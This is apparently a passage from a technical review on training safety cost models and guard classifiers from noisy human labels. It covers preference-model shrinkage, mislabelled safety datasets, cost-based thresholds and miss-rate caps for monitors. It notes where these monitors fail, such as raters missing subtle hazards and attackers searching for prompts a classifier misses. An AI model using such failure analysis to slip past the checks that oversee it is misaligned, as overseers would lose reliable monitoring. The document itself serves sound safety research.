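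The size of the gap between two answers' harm scores can therefore be estimated only from how often raters get the pair wrong. If 73% of raters choose the same answer as more harmful, the gap is 1. If all of them do, we can tell only that the gap is large, and the fitted gap keeps growing until something else, such as a penalty on extreme scores, stops it.

People also make mistakes such as pressing the wrong button, however large the difference between the two behaviours. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the chance of a wrong answer never drops below 5%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fits this constant to data instead, noting that the earlier paper does not explain its choice of 10%.

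Suppose, then, that a rater forms a judgement as Bradley-Terry describes and reports the opposite with probability ε. The more harmful answer gets the rater's vote with probability

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon.$$

If the slip rate ε is 0.1 and 85% of raters choose the same answer in a pair, then σ(Δ) = (0.85 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9375, and the true gap Δ is ln(0.9375/0.0625) = 2.71 logits, the units of Bradley-Terry scores. A fit that ignores slips uses 0.85 as σ(Δ) and gives a gap of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 logits.

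| True gap | Raters who pick the more harmful answer | Gap from a fit that ignores slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.42 |
| 2.71 | 85% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 89% | 2.14 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.20 |

With a slip rate of 10%, agreement cannot exceed 90%, so the gap between two behaviours cannot exceed ln 9, or 2.20, when that pair is fitted on its own. Gaps can add up along a chain of comparisons, so the whole scale can span more than 2.20. But even the smallest gaps shrink by a fifth, and large ones by much more.

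### Why shrinkage matters for a budget

As long as the error rate ε is below one half, the fitted gap between two answers rises with the true gap, so a reward used only to rank answers still ranks the best one first. A cost constraint, however, depends on an average of scores, so errors that change the size of the gaps can affect it.

Suppose raters compare every answer with one on the safety boundary, where the cost is zero. A chatbot gives answers with a true cost of −1 four times in five and answers with a true cost of 5 once in five. Its average cost is 0.2, which exceeds the limit of zero. If ε = 0.1 and the fit ignores slips, the two estimated costs become −0.78 and 2.14, and the average becomes −0.19, so the chatbot passes. The estimates keep every answer in the right order and on the right side of zero, but the average is wrong because slips shrink the scores of the unsafe answers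 more than those of the safe ones.

Even without slips, comparisons alone do not determine the zero point of the scores, and when raters differ in skill they do not determine the scale either. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that multiplying every score by a constant and dividing the raters' skill by the same constant does not change the fit. They fix both the zero point and the scale by centring the scores on zero and setting their spread. This is harmless for a ranking, but in a cost model it would put zero at the average answer, which has no particular connection with safety. The scale also matters when a cost is compared with a fixed threshold. If the average cost must be below −3, an average of −2 fails, but doubling all the scores makes it −4, which passes.

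If ε is known, training can use the formula for $P$ to undo the shrinkage on average. Identifying which labels were flipped is harder. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers someone who knows the true gap, has one label for the pair and thinks a flip is as likely as not. Even this person misjudges whether the label is flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. On a close pair, raters often give the surprising answer even without a flip, so a surprising label is weak evidence of one. Recovering every flip among $n$ comparisons requires gaps of order log $n$, or about 9 for 10,000 comparisons.

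Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight between 1 (trust the label) and 0 (reverse it), and lower the weight when the fitted model strongly contradicts the label. In their tests on a language model with 10–30% of labels flipped, performance did not fall as the flip rate rose. Their guarantee holds only if the first fit already points in the right direction. This limits the method on safety data, because hazards that most raters overlook can produce wrong results, as they do with Dawid and Skene's method.

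### Ties, skipped pairs and unequal raters

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks with simulated raters, each of which departed from perfect judgement in one way. One rater followed the Bradley-Terry model, and another reversed the correct answer 10% of the time. A third declared a tie when two clips had nearly the same total reward, and a fourth skipped the pair when both clips were poor. The last was short-sighted and gave each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it.

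The two raters who gave wrong labels often harmed performance badly. Ties and skips did not, and on a hard four-legged walking task they gave better results than forced choices by a perfect rater. These experiments concern rewards, where letting raters decline to choose seems reasonable, but skipping could do more damage to a cost model. If raters skip pairs in which both behaviours are bad, the model never learns which hazards are worse. Short-sightedness is more clearly a safety problem. If a rater's weighting shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for each step back from the end of a clip, a near-collision 20 steps before the end has only 12% of the weight of one at the end.

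A tie is evidence that two answers have similar costs, so a tie with an answer known to be hazardous is evidence that the other is hazardous too. In the Rao-Kupper model, one of two standard extensions described in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), a rater calls the first answer more harmful with probability σ(Δ − log ν), where Δ is now the first answer's cost minus the second's. The constant ν is at least 1 and sets how readily raters declare ties. With ν = 2, raters declare a tie a third of the time when the costs are equal and 7% of the time when they differ by 3. In the other extension, Davidson's, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' merits, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) summarises it. Some training methods cannot use ties. *Reliability-Aware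 LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, much as Dawid and Skene did, and then discards the pairs it predicts to be ties, because its training step needs a winner.

Raters also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. Shejole and colleagues model rater $s$ as choosing correctly with probability $\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)$, where $\beta_s$ is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for an adversary. An older model, Crowd-BT, instead gives each rater a separate slip rate. The two models' predictions differ most in obvious cases. At $\Delta$ = 6, a rater with $\beta_s$ = 0.5 is right 95% of the time, while a rater with a 20% slip rate is right only 80% of the time. The first model suits a rater who lacks the knowledge for fine distinctions, and the second suits one who is not paying attention. A pool of crowdworkers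 probably has both, and *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulates both, with slip rates of up to 20%. Most of its simulated raters had error rates between 15% and 40%, similar to the 12–37% that an earlier study found in people.

### Rare disasters and the dead zone

Slips shrink the largest gaps most, and in many control tasks the largest costs account for much of the average. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that is more likely to get into further trouble after hitting an obstacle, so a few trajectories accumulate very high costs and the true cost distribution has a heavy tail. They argue that a Bradley-Terry fit tends to produce a roughly symmetric distribution instead, which underestimates the average cost and lets a dangerous policy pass as safe.

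Their remedy, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), keeps the comparison term and changes the term for trajectories labelled unsafe. Ordinary training pushes the score $C$ of such a trajectory above zero. PbCRL pushes it above a margin δ, by using the loss

$$-\log\sigma(C-\delta).$$

The region between 0 and δ is the dead zone. Raising δ from 0 to 1 increases the loss for an unsafe trajectory that scores 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.97 and makes the upward push on its score about 1.6 times as strong. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, every unsafe trajectory scores higher at every later step with the dead zone than without it.

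The theorem shows that the tail becomes heavier but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. The margin, δ, is the same for a slight violation and a pile-up, so the comparisons still have to separate them. Someone also has to choose δ. In tests on two navigation tasks, a δ of 1 matched the true cost distribution best, while a δ of 2 made the agent too cautious.

PbCRL still reduced cost substantially. In a navigation task with a budget of 20, an agent trained with the standard cost model reached a true average cost of 26.97. PbCRL lowered this to 18.50, with only slightly less return (23.41 against 24.26). It also stayed within budget on all six simulated robot tasks, whereas the standard model exceeded it on five. Part of the improvement came from labelling new trajectories during training. Without those labels, PbCRL's cost in the navigation task was 22.70.

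All this assumes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, that human feedback is free of noise and inconsistency. Misses would weaken the method where it adapts to new behaviour. During training, PbCRL adjusts δ so that the share of trajectories with positive scores matches the share that raters label unsafe. If 30% of trajectories are unsafe, and raters miss 20% of those (μ = 0.20) and wrongly flag 1% of the safe ones (ν = 0.01), they label only 24.7% unsafe. PbCRL would then match too low a share of violations, which would shrink the margin meant to protect against underestimation.

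### Raters with different standards

So far each pair has had one true gap. When raters hold different standards, there may be no such thing, and a single cost model has to merge their views somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received. They prove that, if the data cover random pairs of items, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the items by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

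$$BC(a)=\text{the average, over all items } b, \text{ of } P(a \text{ chosen over } b).$$

For example, raters might compare two answers to a medical question, one polite but with a wrong dose and the other correct but rude. Seven in ten raters have no medical training and rate the harm at 1 for the wrong dose and 2 for the rudeness. The other three are pharmacists, who rate it at 100 and 0. The average harm is 30.7 for the wrong dose and 1.4 for the rudeness, but 70% of raters choose the rude answer as more harmful, so the cost model scores it higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The pharmacists' votes would be the same if they thought the wrong dose only slightly worse than the rudeness.

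The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the data also includes two vague answers. The untrained raters find both less harmful than either original answer, and the pharmacists place both between the original two. The wrong dose is now judged more harmful in 77% of its comparisons, while the rude answer is still judged more harmful in 70%. Their order has reversed, although no rater has changed any opinion. A cost model's ranking can therefore shift between rounds of training just because the chatbot has started to produce different answers.

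Disagreement does not always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking agrees with the average if raters' scores vary around the average in the same way for every item, under mild conditions on that variation. The wrong-dose example does not meet this requirement, because only specialists recognise the danger. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons do not always determine which item has the higher average, so no algorithm can solve the general case. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices from differing raters also cannot identify how preferences are distributed among them, which takes rankings of three or more answers.

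Distributional preference learning gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model predicts a mean and a variance, and disagreement about an answer shows up as a large variance. A developer can then judge answers by the pessimistic end of the distribution. If higher scores mean more harmful answers, that end would be a high quantile, so an answer that a minority considers dangerous would be treated as harmful even if its average score were low.

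One test of the idea used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. It measured how often a model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. A distributional model did so for 32.1% when judged by its average score, but for only 13.4% when judged by its 1% quantile. With the 1% quantile, its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66.2%, two points below the standard model's.

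This is a large gain for a small loss, though the hidden context here was a mixture of two sets of instructions, not of people with different values. The method also can't distinguish careless raters from thoughtful dissenters, since both widen the distribution. A cautious developer would therefore restrict some answers only because the labels were sloppy.

### "Safer" misread as "safe"

Some of the worst problems with comparative labels involve no rater error. Kumar and colleagues wanted pairs with a safe "chosen" answer and an unsafe "rejected" one, so they used GPT-4o-mini to classify both answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. It classified 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, compared with 6.6% in HH-RLHF. The main problem in HH-RLHF was the rejected answers, 87.2% of which it classified as safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only the 10,931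 pairs that met both criteria, or 11.8% of the total.

Subtraction from these figures gives the share of each kind of pair:

| Judge's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

If the question was which answer is safer and the judge is right, only the last row necessarily contains wrong comparisons. About one pair in 300 in PKU-SafeRLHF falls in that row. Kumar and colleagues call the dataset's labels "effectively inverted", which is too strong for the great majority of discarded pairs. In those pairs the rater may well have picked the safer answer, and the mistake is to read "safer" as "safe".

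The paper's example from PKU-SafeRLHF looks like a wrong comparison. A user asks how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The chosen answer discusses where to hide it, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. In the HH-RLHF example, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the rejected answer is a refusal. The paper explains that "rejected" in that dataset means less helpful, so the rater may have correctly judged which answer was more helpful rather than which was safer.

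These faults need different remedies. More raters per pair would expose a careless comparison, but when both answers are unsafe, they would only confirm which one is safer. Yes-or-no safety labels on each answer show that both are unsafe. Discarding the pair also works for a method that needs one safe and one unsafe answer, but it loses the information about which hazard is worse. The judge's verdicts can't be used to identify mistakes in that ordering, so the table cannot show how common they are.

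In a check on 200 chatbot responses, the judge agreed with human annotators on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge labelled safe a response that the annotators called unsafe. If it made the same kind of error on the datasets, 82.2% is an underestimate.

### The case for yes-or-no labels

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes dropping comparisons from the cost model and training it only on yes-or-no labels. When two answers are both safe, a comparison still pushes up the score of the less safe one. The paper also argues that comparisons will overwhelm the yes-or-no labels, because $k$ answers to a prompt give $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. In its worked example, a very safe answer scores −0.9. With five answers and therefore ten comparisons, the loss is lowest when a second safe answer scores about +0.1, which is on the unsafe side.

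The example is weaker evidence than it appears, because it sets ten comparisons of the same two answers against only five yes-or-no terms. In the Safe RLHF loss, every comparison comes with a yes-or-no term for each of its answers, so the comparisons cannot outnumber those terms. With one such term per comparison, the second answer's best score is −0.45, well below zero. Comparisons between safe answers still pull scores towards the boundary at zero, but in this case not across it.

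The experimental evidence is harder to dismiss. On 1,000 test answers from the Safe RLHF data, the Safe RLHF cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels from the same data caught 526 unsafe answers and flagged only 22 safe ones. Yet the cost model's accuracy on this test was only 58%, far below the 85–96% agreement with crowdworkers that Dai and colleagues reported for it. Something besides the use of comparisons, perhaps a difference in the test data, probably explains part of the gap.

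Yes-or-no labels also contain errors, and the classifier learns them. In a separate test, a version trained on a purpose-built dataset passed 898 of 1,000 responses from a chatbot trained against it, and human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. That is about 6%, the same share as for the Safe RLHF cost model, which passed only 230 responses. The new classifier raised fewer false alarms than the cost model, but its "safe" verdicts were no more reliable.

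One expert wrote and labelled most of that dataset, and a small team settled disagreements by discussion. This makes the labels consistent but gives no estimate of μ or ν. The classifier will also miss any hazard the expert habitually overlooks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also acknowledges that its labels do not record how severe a harm is.

A yes-or-no label also depends on how strict the rater is. Suppose two answers have costs of 0.5 and −0.5. A strict rater who objects to any cost above −1 calls both unsafe, while a lenient rater who objects only to costs above 1 calls both safe. They disagree on both labels but agree that the first answer is worse. If a company replaces half of its strict raters with lenient ones, the boundary in its yes-or-no data moves, while the comparisons stay the same. Comparisons avoid this error because they don't specify where the boundary lies, but a cost budget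 needs a boundary.

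## Theory of the threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

A guard classifier, a model that flags unsafe prompts or responses when a system is in use, also needs a boundary between safe and unsafe. Developers set this boundary by choosing a decision threshold, the score at or above which the system treats an item as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more hazards but blocks more harmless answers, so the right choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

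### The cost-minimising threshold

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being unsafe. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is safe, so blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$, where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm. Passing it is a mistake only if it is unsafe, which gives an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, where $C_M$ is the cost of a miss. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the resulting rule, which is to flag the item when

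$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_M.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the threshold

$$t^* = \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}.$$

The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. A Safe RLHF score is the logarithm of the odds that an answer is unsafe, so the threshold for that score is minus the logarithm of this ratio.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold $t^*$ | As a Safe RLHF score |
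|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.091 | −2.3 |
| 99 | 0.01 | −4.6 |

If Dai and colleagues had applied their limit of −3 to each answer instead of to the average, they would have treated a miss as about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

The cost of a false alarm, $C_{FA}$, is the extra cost of blocking a safe answer instead of passing it. The cost of a miss, $C_M$, is the extra cost of passing an unsafe answer instead of blocking it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the threshold in this form for medical decisions, starting from the values of all four outcomes.

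The rule needs calibrated probabilities only near the threshold. Flores and colleagues point out that it is enough for items scored above $t^*$ to be unsafe at a rate above $t^*$, and for items scored below $t^*$ to be unsafe at a rate below it. At a threshold of 0.091, a model that gives 0.6 to items that are unsafe 90% of the time still makes the right decision on them. But calibration is hard to check near low thresholds. Among 1,000 answers that each have a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, about 10 will be unsafe, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 1.8%.

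A change in the base rate also shifts the probabilities. Suppose half of the training answers were unsafe but only 2% are unsafe in use. An answer with a score of 0.5 then has a 50% chance of being unsafe in the training data but only a 2% chance in use. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, blocking is worthwhile only once the original score reaches 0.83. This correction assumes that the unsafe answers in use resemble those in training. If the base rate is uncertain, the model has to be calibrated across the whole range of scores where the threshold might fall.

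### Sending an item to a person

A system can also send an item to a human reviewer. If a review costs $r$ and the reviewer is always right, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to pass an item when $p\,C_M < r$, block it when $(1-p)\,C_{FA} < r$, and send it for review otherwise. With costs of 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 0.3 for a review, the system passes items below 0.03, blocks those above 0.70 and sends the rest to the reviewer. With the same error costs, a review that cost more than 0.91 would never be worthwhile.

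Reviewers make mistakes, which adds $p\mu C_M + (1-p)\nu C_{FA}$ to the expected cost of a review. With a miss rate of μ = 0.20 and a false-alarm rate of ν = 0.01, the range of $p$ worth reviewing shrinks to between 0.039 and 0.23. Most of the reduction is at the top of the range, where answers are more likely to be unsafe, because the reviewer lets through one in five unsafe answers. An answer with an even chance of being unsafe should therefore go to an excellent reviewer but not to this one, because the expected cost is 1.3 for reviewing it and 0.5 for blocking it.

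*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies a version of this idea to security alerts, with a miss costing 10 times as much as a false alarm. The system sends an alert to an analyst if its calibrated probability is at least 0.0909. It also sends alerts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, which the paper classes as highly uncertain. But those alerts are already above 0.0909, so the extra rule never changes a decision. Uncertainty matters most near the threshold, which is far below one half when a miss costs much more than a false alarm.

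### Choosing a classifier when the costs are uncertain

Developers rarely know the cost ratio precisely. Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis first describes what each classifier can do and brings in the costs afterwards. An ROC curve plots a classifier's hit rate, the share of unsafe items that it flags, against its false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. With a base rate π, a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, the expected cost per item is

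$$\pi(1-H)\,C_M + (1-\pi)F\,C_{FA}.$$

All points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope $(1-\pi)C_{FA}/(\pi C_M)$. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, negative items outnumber positive ones by five to one. The slope is 5 when the errors cost the same and 1/5 when a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. The classifier with the lowest expected cost tends to have few false alarms when the slope is steep and few misses when it is shallow.

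Suppose a developer has two classifiers for 100,000 answers, 2% of them unsafe. Classifier A catches 80% of unsafe answers and flags 1% of safe ones, while B catches 95% and flags 10%.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 400 | 100 |
| False alarms | 980 | 9,800 |
| Total cost at 10 to 1 | 4,980 | 10,800 |
| Total cost at 99 to 1 | 40,580 | 19,700 |

B prevents 300 misses but adds 8,820 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than 29.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below that number. Provost and Fawcett extend this comparison to any number of classifiers by drawing the convex hull, the outer boundary around all their ROC points. A classifier inside the hull is never the best choice, however bad each type of error is and whatever the base rate.

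Noisy test labels distort the classifiers' measured rates much more than they distort the comparison between classifiers. Suppose raters with μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.01 label the 100,000 answers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifiers' mistakes. Classifier A's hit rate would appear to be 50% instead of 80%, because many of the answers labelled unsafe are actually safe and A correctly passes them. The break-even ratio between A and B would move only from 29 to 27.

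### How noisy labels shift the threshold

A cost model that learns these raters' labels perfectly predicts the probability of an "unsafe" label, $0.79p+0.01$, so the threshold has to move to the same scale:

$$t_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\mu-\nu)\,t^* + \nu.$$

A developer who leaves the threshold at $t^*$ is in effect using a different cost ratio, shown in the last column.

| Intended cost ratio | $t^*$ | Correct threshold on the noisy scale | Cost ratio applied if the threshold stays at $t^*$ |
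|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0818 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 0.0476 | 0.0476 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.0196 | 0.0255 | 81 |
| 99 | 0.0100 | 0.0179 | infinite |

When a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the uncorrected threshold is 0.01. Raters flag 1% of safe answers, so no answer scores below 0.01 and every answer is flagged. When a miss costs 10 times as much, the uncorrected threshold passes answers with up to a 10.2% chance of being unsafe, though the limit should be 9.1%.

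The direction of the error changes because misses lower the scores and false alarms raise them. Among answers that are almost certainly safe there are few hazards to miss, so false alarms have the larger effect. The two effects cancel where

$$t^* = \frac{\nu}{\mu+\nu},$$

or 0.048 in this example. That corresponds to a cost ratio of μ/ν, which is 20. If a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring label noise makes the system too strict. If it is less than 20 times as bad, the system is too lax.

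The correction is sensitive to errors in ν when misses are weighted much more heavily than false alarms. Suppose a developer uses a ratio of 99 to 1, assumes ν = 0.01 and sets the threshold at 0.0179. If ν is really 0.02, every answer scores above the threshold and the system flags everything. If ν is really 0.005, the system passes answers with up to a 1.6% chance of being unsafe, instead of the intended 1%. The same errors in ν matter much less at a ratio of 10 to 1.

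A single threshold also can't suit all hazards if raters find some harder to spot. Suppose raters miss 60% of unsafe answers involving a subtle hazard. At the corrected threshold of 0.0818, the system passes answers of this kind with up to an 18% chance of being unsafe. That treats a miss as only 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm, even though these hazards most need caution.

### Weighting the training loss

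Instead of moving the threshold, a developer can make mistakes on unsafe items count more during training. Provost and Fawcett mention an older form of this, which adds more of the costly items to the training set, and note that few studies had compared such methods. If each unsafe item has a weight $w$ in the logistic loss, the best possible prediction for an item is

$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

This exceeds one half when $p$ exceeds $1/(1+w)$, so setting $w$ to the cost ratio and flagging items above one half gives the same decisions as applying the threshold $t^*$ to an unweighted model.

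The equivalence holds for a model that can fit the probabilities exactly. A smaller model can't fit them equally well everywhere, and weighting makes it fit best where the decisions are close. But weighted scores are no longer probabilities. With a weight of 10, an answer with a 2% chance of being unsafe scores 0.17. Weighting also requires retraining the model whenever the cost ratio changes, while moving the threshold does not. Moving the threshold is the better default for a guard classifier whose probabilities are reasonably accurate.

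Weighting doesn't avoid the problem of label noise either. In the batch of 100,000, raters wrongly flagged 980 safe items and correctly passed 97,020. If each flag has a weight of 99, the false alarms count as much as the correct passes, so a perfectly safe answer scores exactly one half and the system flags it. The correct weight for these labels is about 55 at a cost ratio of 99 to 1, and 11.2 at 10 to 1.

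### Capping the miss rate

Some developers will not want to put a price on a miss at all. Neyman-Pearson classification lets them set a maximum miss rate, α, and then minimise false alarms. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, describe a standard algorithm that works with any scoring model. The developer sets aside $n$ unsafe items, scores them and sorts the scores. If the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of these scores, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds α is at most

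$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

The algorithm picks the largest $k$ that keeps this probability at or below a chosen limit, δ. With α and δ both at 0.05, it needs at least 59 unsafe items, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At a base rate of 2%, finding that many takes about 3,000 randomly sampled answers. With 59 unsafe items, the threshold is the lowest score among them. With 93, one can fall below the threshold.

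Wrong labels usually make the cap on the miss rate too strict. In the batch of 100,000, 38% of the items labelled unsafe are really safe. To miss no more than 5% of the items labelled unsafe, a classifier has to flag at least 87% of these mislabelled safe items. If they are typical safe answers, it will also flag at least 87% of all safe answers. Yao and colleagues give a milder example with simulated scores, in which 15% of the items in each labelled class belong to the other. The distributions in that example imply a true miss rate of 0.6% instead of 5%, and a false-alarm rate of 70% instead of 36%.

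Their correction subtracts an estimate of the difference between the apparent miss rate and the true one:

$$\frac{1-m_0}{m_0-m_1}\,(A_U-A_S).$$

Here $m_0$ is the share of items labelled unsafe that are actually unsafe, and $m_1$ is the share of items labelled safe that are actually unsafe. The classifier flags a share $A_U$ of the items labelled unsafe and a share $A_S$ of the items labelled safe. Classifier A appears to miss 50% of hazards in the noisy batch. Subtracting the correction of 30 percentage points gives its true miss rate, 20%.

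Overestimating the noise is dangerous because the correction then subtracts too much. If the developer believed that 50% of the "unsafe" labels were wrong instead of 38%, classifier A's estimated miss rate would be about 1%. Yao and colleagues therefore ask experts for estimates that err on the low side. They found that even with unbiased estimates, the miss rate exceeded the cap more often than the guarantee allows.

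Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, remove the need to know the noise rates. They recover the rates from noisy labels by assuming that the log-odds between classes are a linear function of chosen features. Their classifiers performed nearly as well as ones that used the true quantities, on both simulated and real data.

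Both corrections assume that a rater's chance of error depends only on whether the item is truly safe or unsafe. If raters overlook subtle hazards, the true miss rate can exceed the cap. Suppose one hazard in five is subtle and raters label all of these safe. A classifier that misses 5% of the obvious hazards and 70% of the subtle ones has a true miss rate of 18%, but it will appear to meet a 5% cap because the set-aside items include only obvious hazards.

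### Conformal risk control and Learn then Test

Conformal risk control needs fewer labelled hazards because its guarantee is weaker. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, guarantee that the expected loss on a new item is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets, which are the labelled items used to choose the threshold. For misses, the method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

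$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $m$ is the number of the $n$ calibration hazards that score below the threshold. With 100 hazards and α = 0.05, it allows four misses, while the Neyman-Pearson algorithm with δ = 0.05 allows one. The price is that about 44% of calibration sets will produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%. In a test on images of gut polyps with a cap of 10%, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual runs must have exceeded the cap.

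*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) restores the stronger guarantee and applies it to more kinds of error. For each threshold in a list of candidates, the method tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α, and keeps the threshold if the data reject that hypothesis. It also adjusts for the number of tests, so that with probability at least 1 − δ every threshold it keeps has a risk of at most α. One adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. Another tests the candidates in a fixed order, such as from strictest to laxest, and stops at the first failure. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold.

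| Method | Guarantee on the miss rate | Fewest hazards for a 5% cap | Fewest hazards for a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman-Pearson | Within the cap with 95% probability | 59 | 299 |
| Conformal risk control | Within the cap on average | 19 | 99 |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | Within the cap with 95% probability | 59 | 299 |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni with 100 candidates | Within the cap with 95% probability | 149 | 757 |

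Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The miss rate has this property, but the share of flags that are false alarms does not. For losses that can go up and down, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) notes that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly and provides guarantees for other algorithms. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the original method still works approximately if the calibration set is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds. Learn then Test doesn't require a monotonic loss, and it can choose among candidates other than thresholds. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies risk control to system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general chatbot into a guard classifier. It searches for the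 prompt that passes the most harmless queries while keeping missed attacks under a certified cap.

The protection a cap provides depends on which rate it limits. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for software agents that operate phone apps, uses conformal risk control to limit harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. If 2% of proposed actions are harmful, a 1% cap allows half of the harmful ones to be executed. The paper describes this cap as keeping harmful actions to 1% of autonomous ones, but the denominator also includes the actions that the system blocks. If the system blocks half of all proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions it executes could be harmful.

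A cap on one error rate leaves the other uncontrolled. In the main experiments of *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) capped the false alarm rate of monitors that check a chatbot's output as it appears. The caps held on two datasets of harmful conversations. But monitors based on Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in one dataset, while a model trained for the other dataset caught nearly all of them there.

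The effect of wrong calibration labels on these guarantees depends on the kind of mistake. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies a related method that gives each item a set of possible labels, with a 90% chance of including the true one. In a simulation with ten classes, 5% of the training and calibration items were given wrong labels. When the mistakes were spread evenly over the classes, the sets became larger and included the true label about 94% of the time. When the mistakes relabelled the rarest classes as the most common one, the sets included the true label less than 90% of the time. This second case is closest to raters passing rare hazards as safe. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise* (Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to risk control and concludes that a user should "feel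 safe" if this kind of noise can be avoided. In safety labelling it often can't be, so that reassurance doesn't apply.

All these guarantees assume that future items resemble the calibration items. They no longer hold once the developer trains a policy against the cost model, or an attacker searches for prompts that the classifier misses. Recalibrating on fresh labels restores them.

### Requiring every hypothesis to agree

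The strictest rule treats an action as safe only if it is safe under every hypothesis that fits the labels. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) builds this rule into an algorithm called SABRE. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about which actions are safe and one policy known to be safe, such as standing still. It discards every hypothesis that contradicts a label, explores using only policies that are safe under all the remaining hypotheses, and requests labels only where those hypotheses conflict. In a small simulated task, SABRE took no unsafe actions over 7,000 episodes, ended with a near-optimal return, and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

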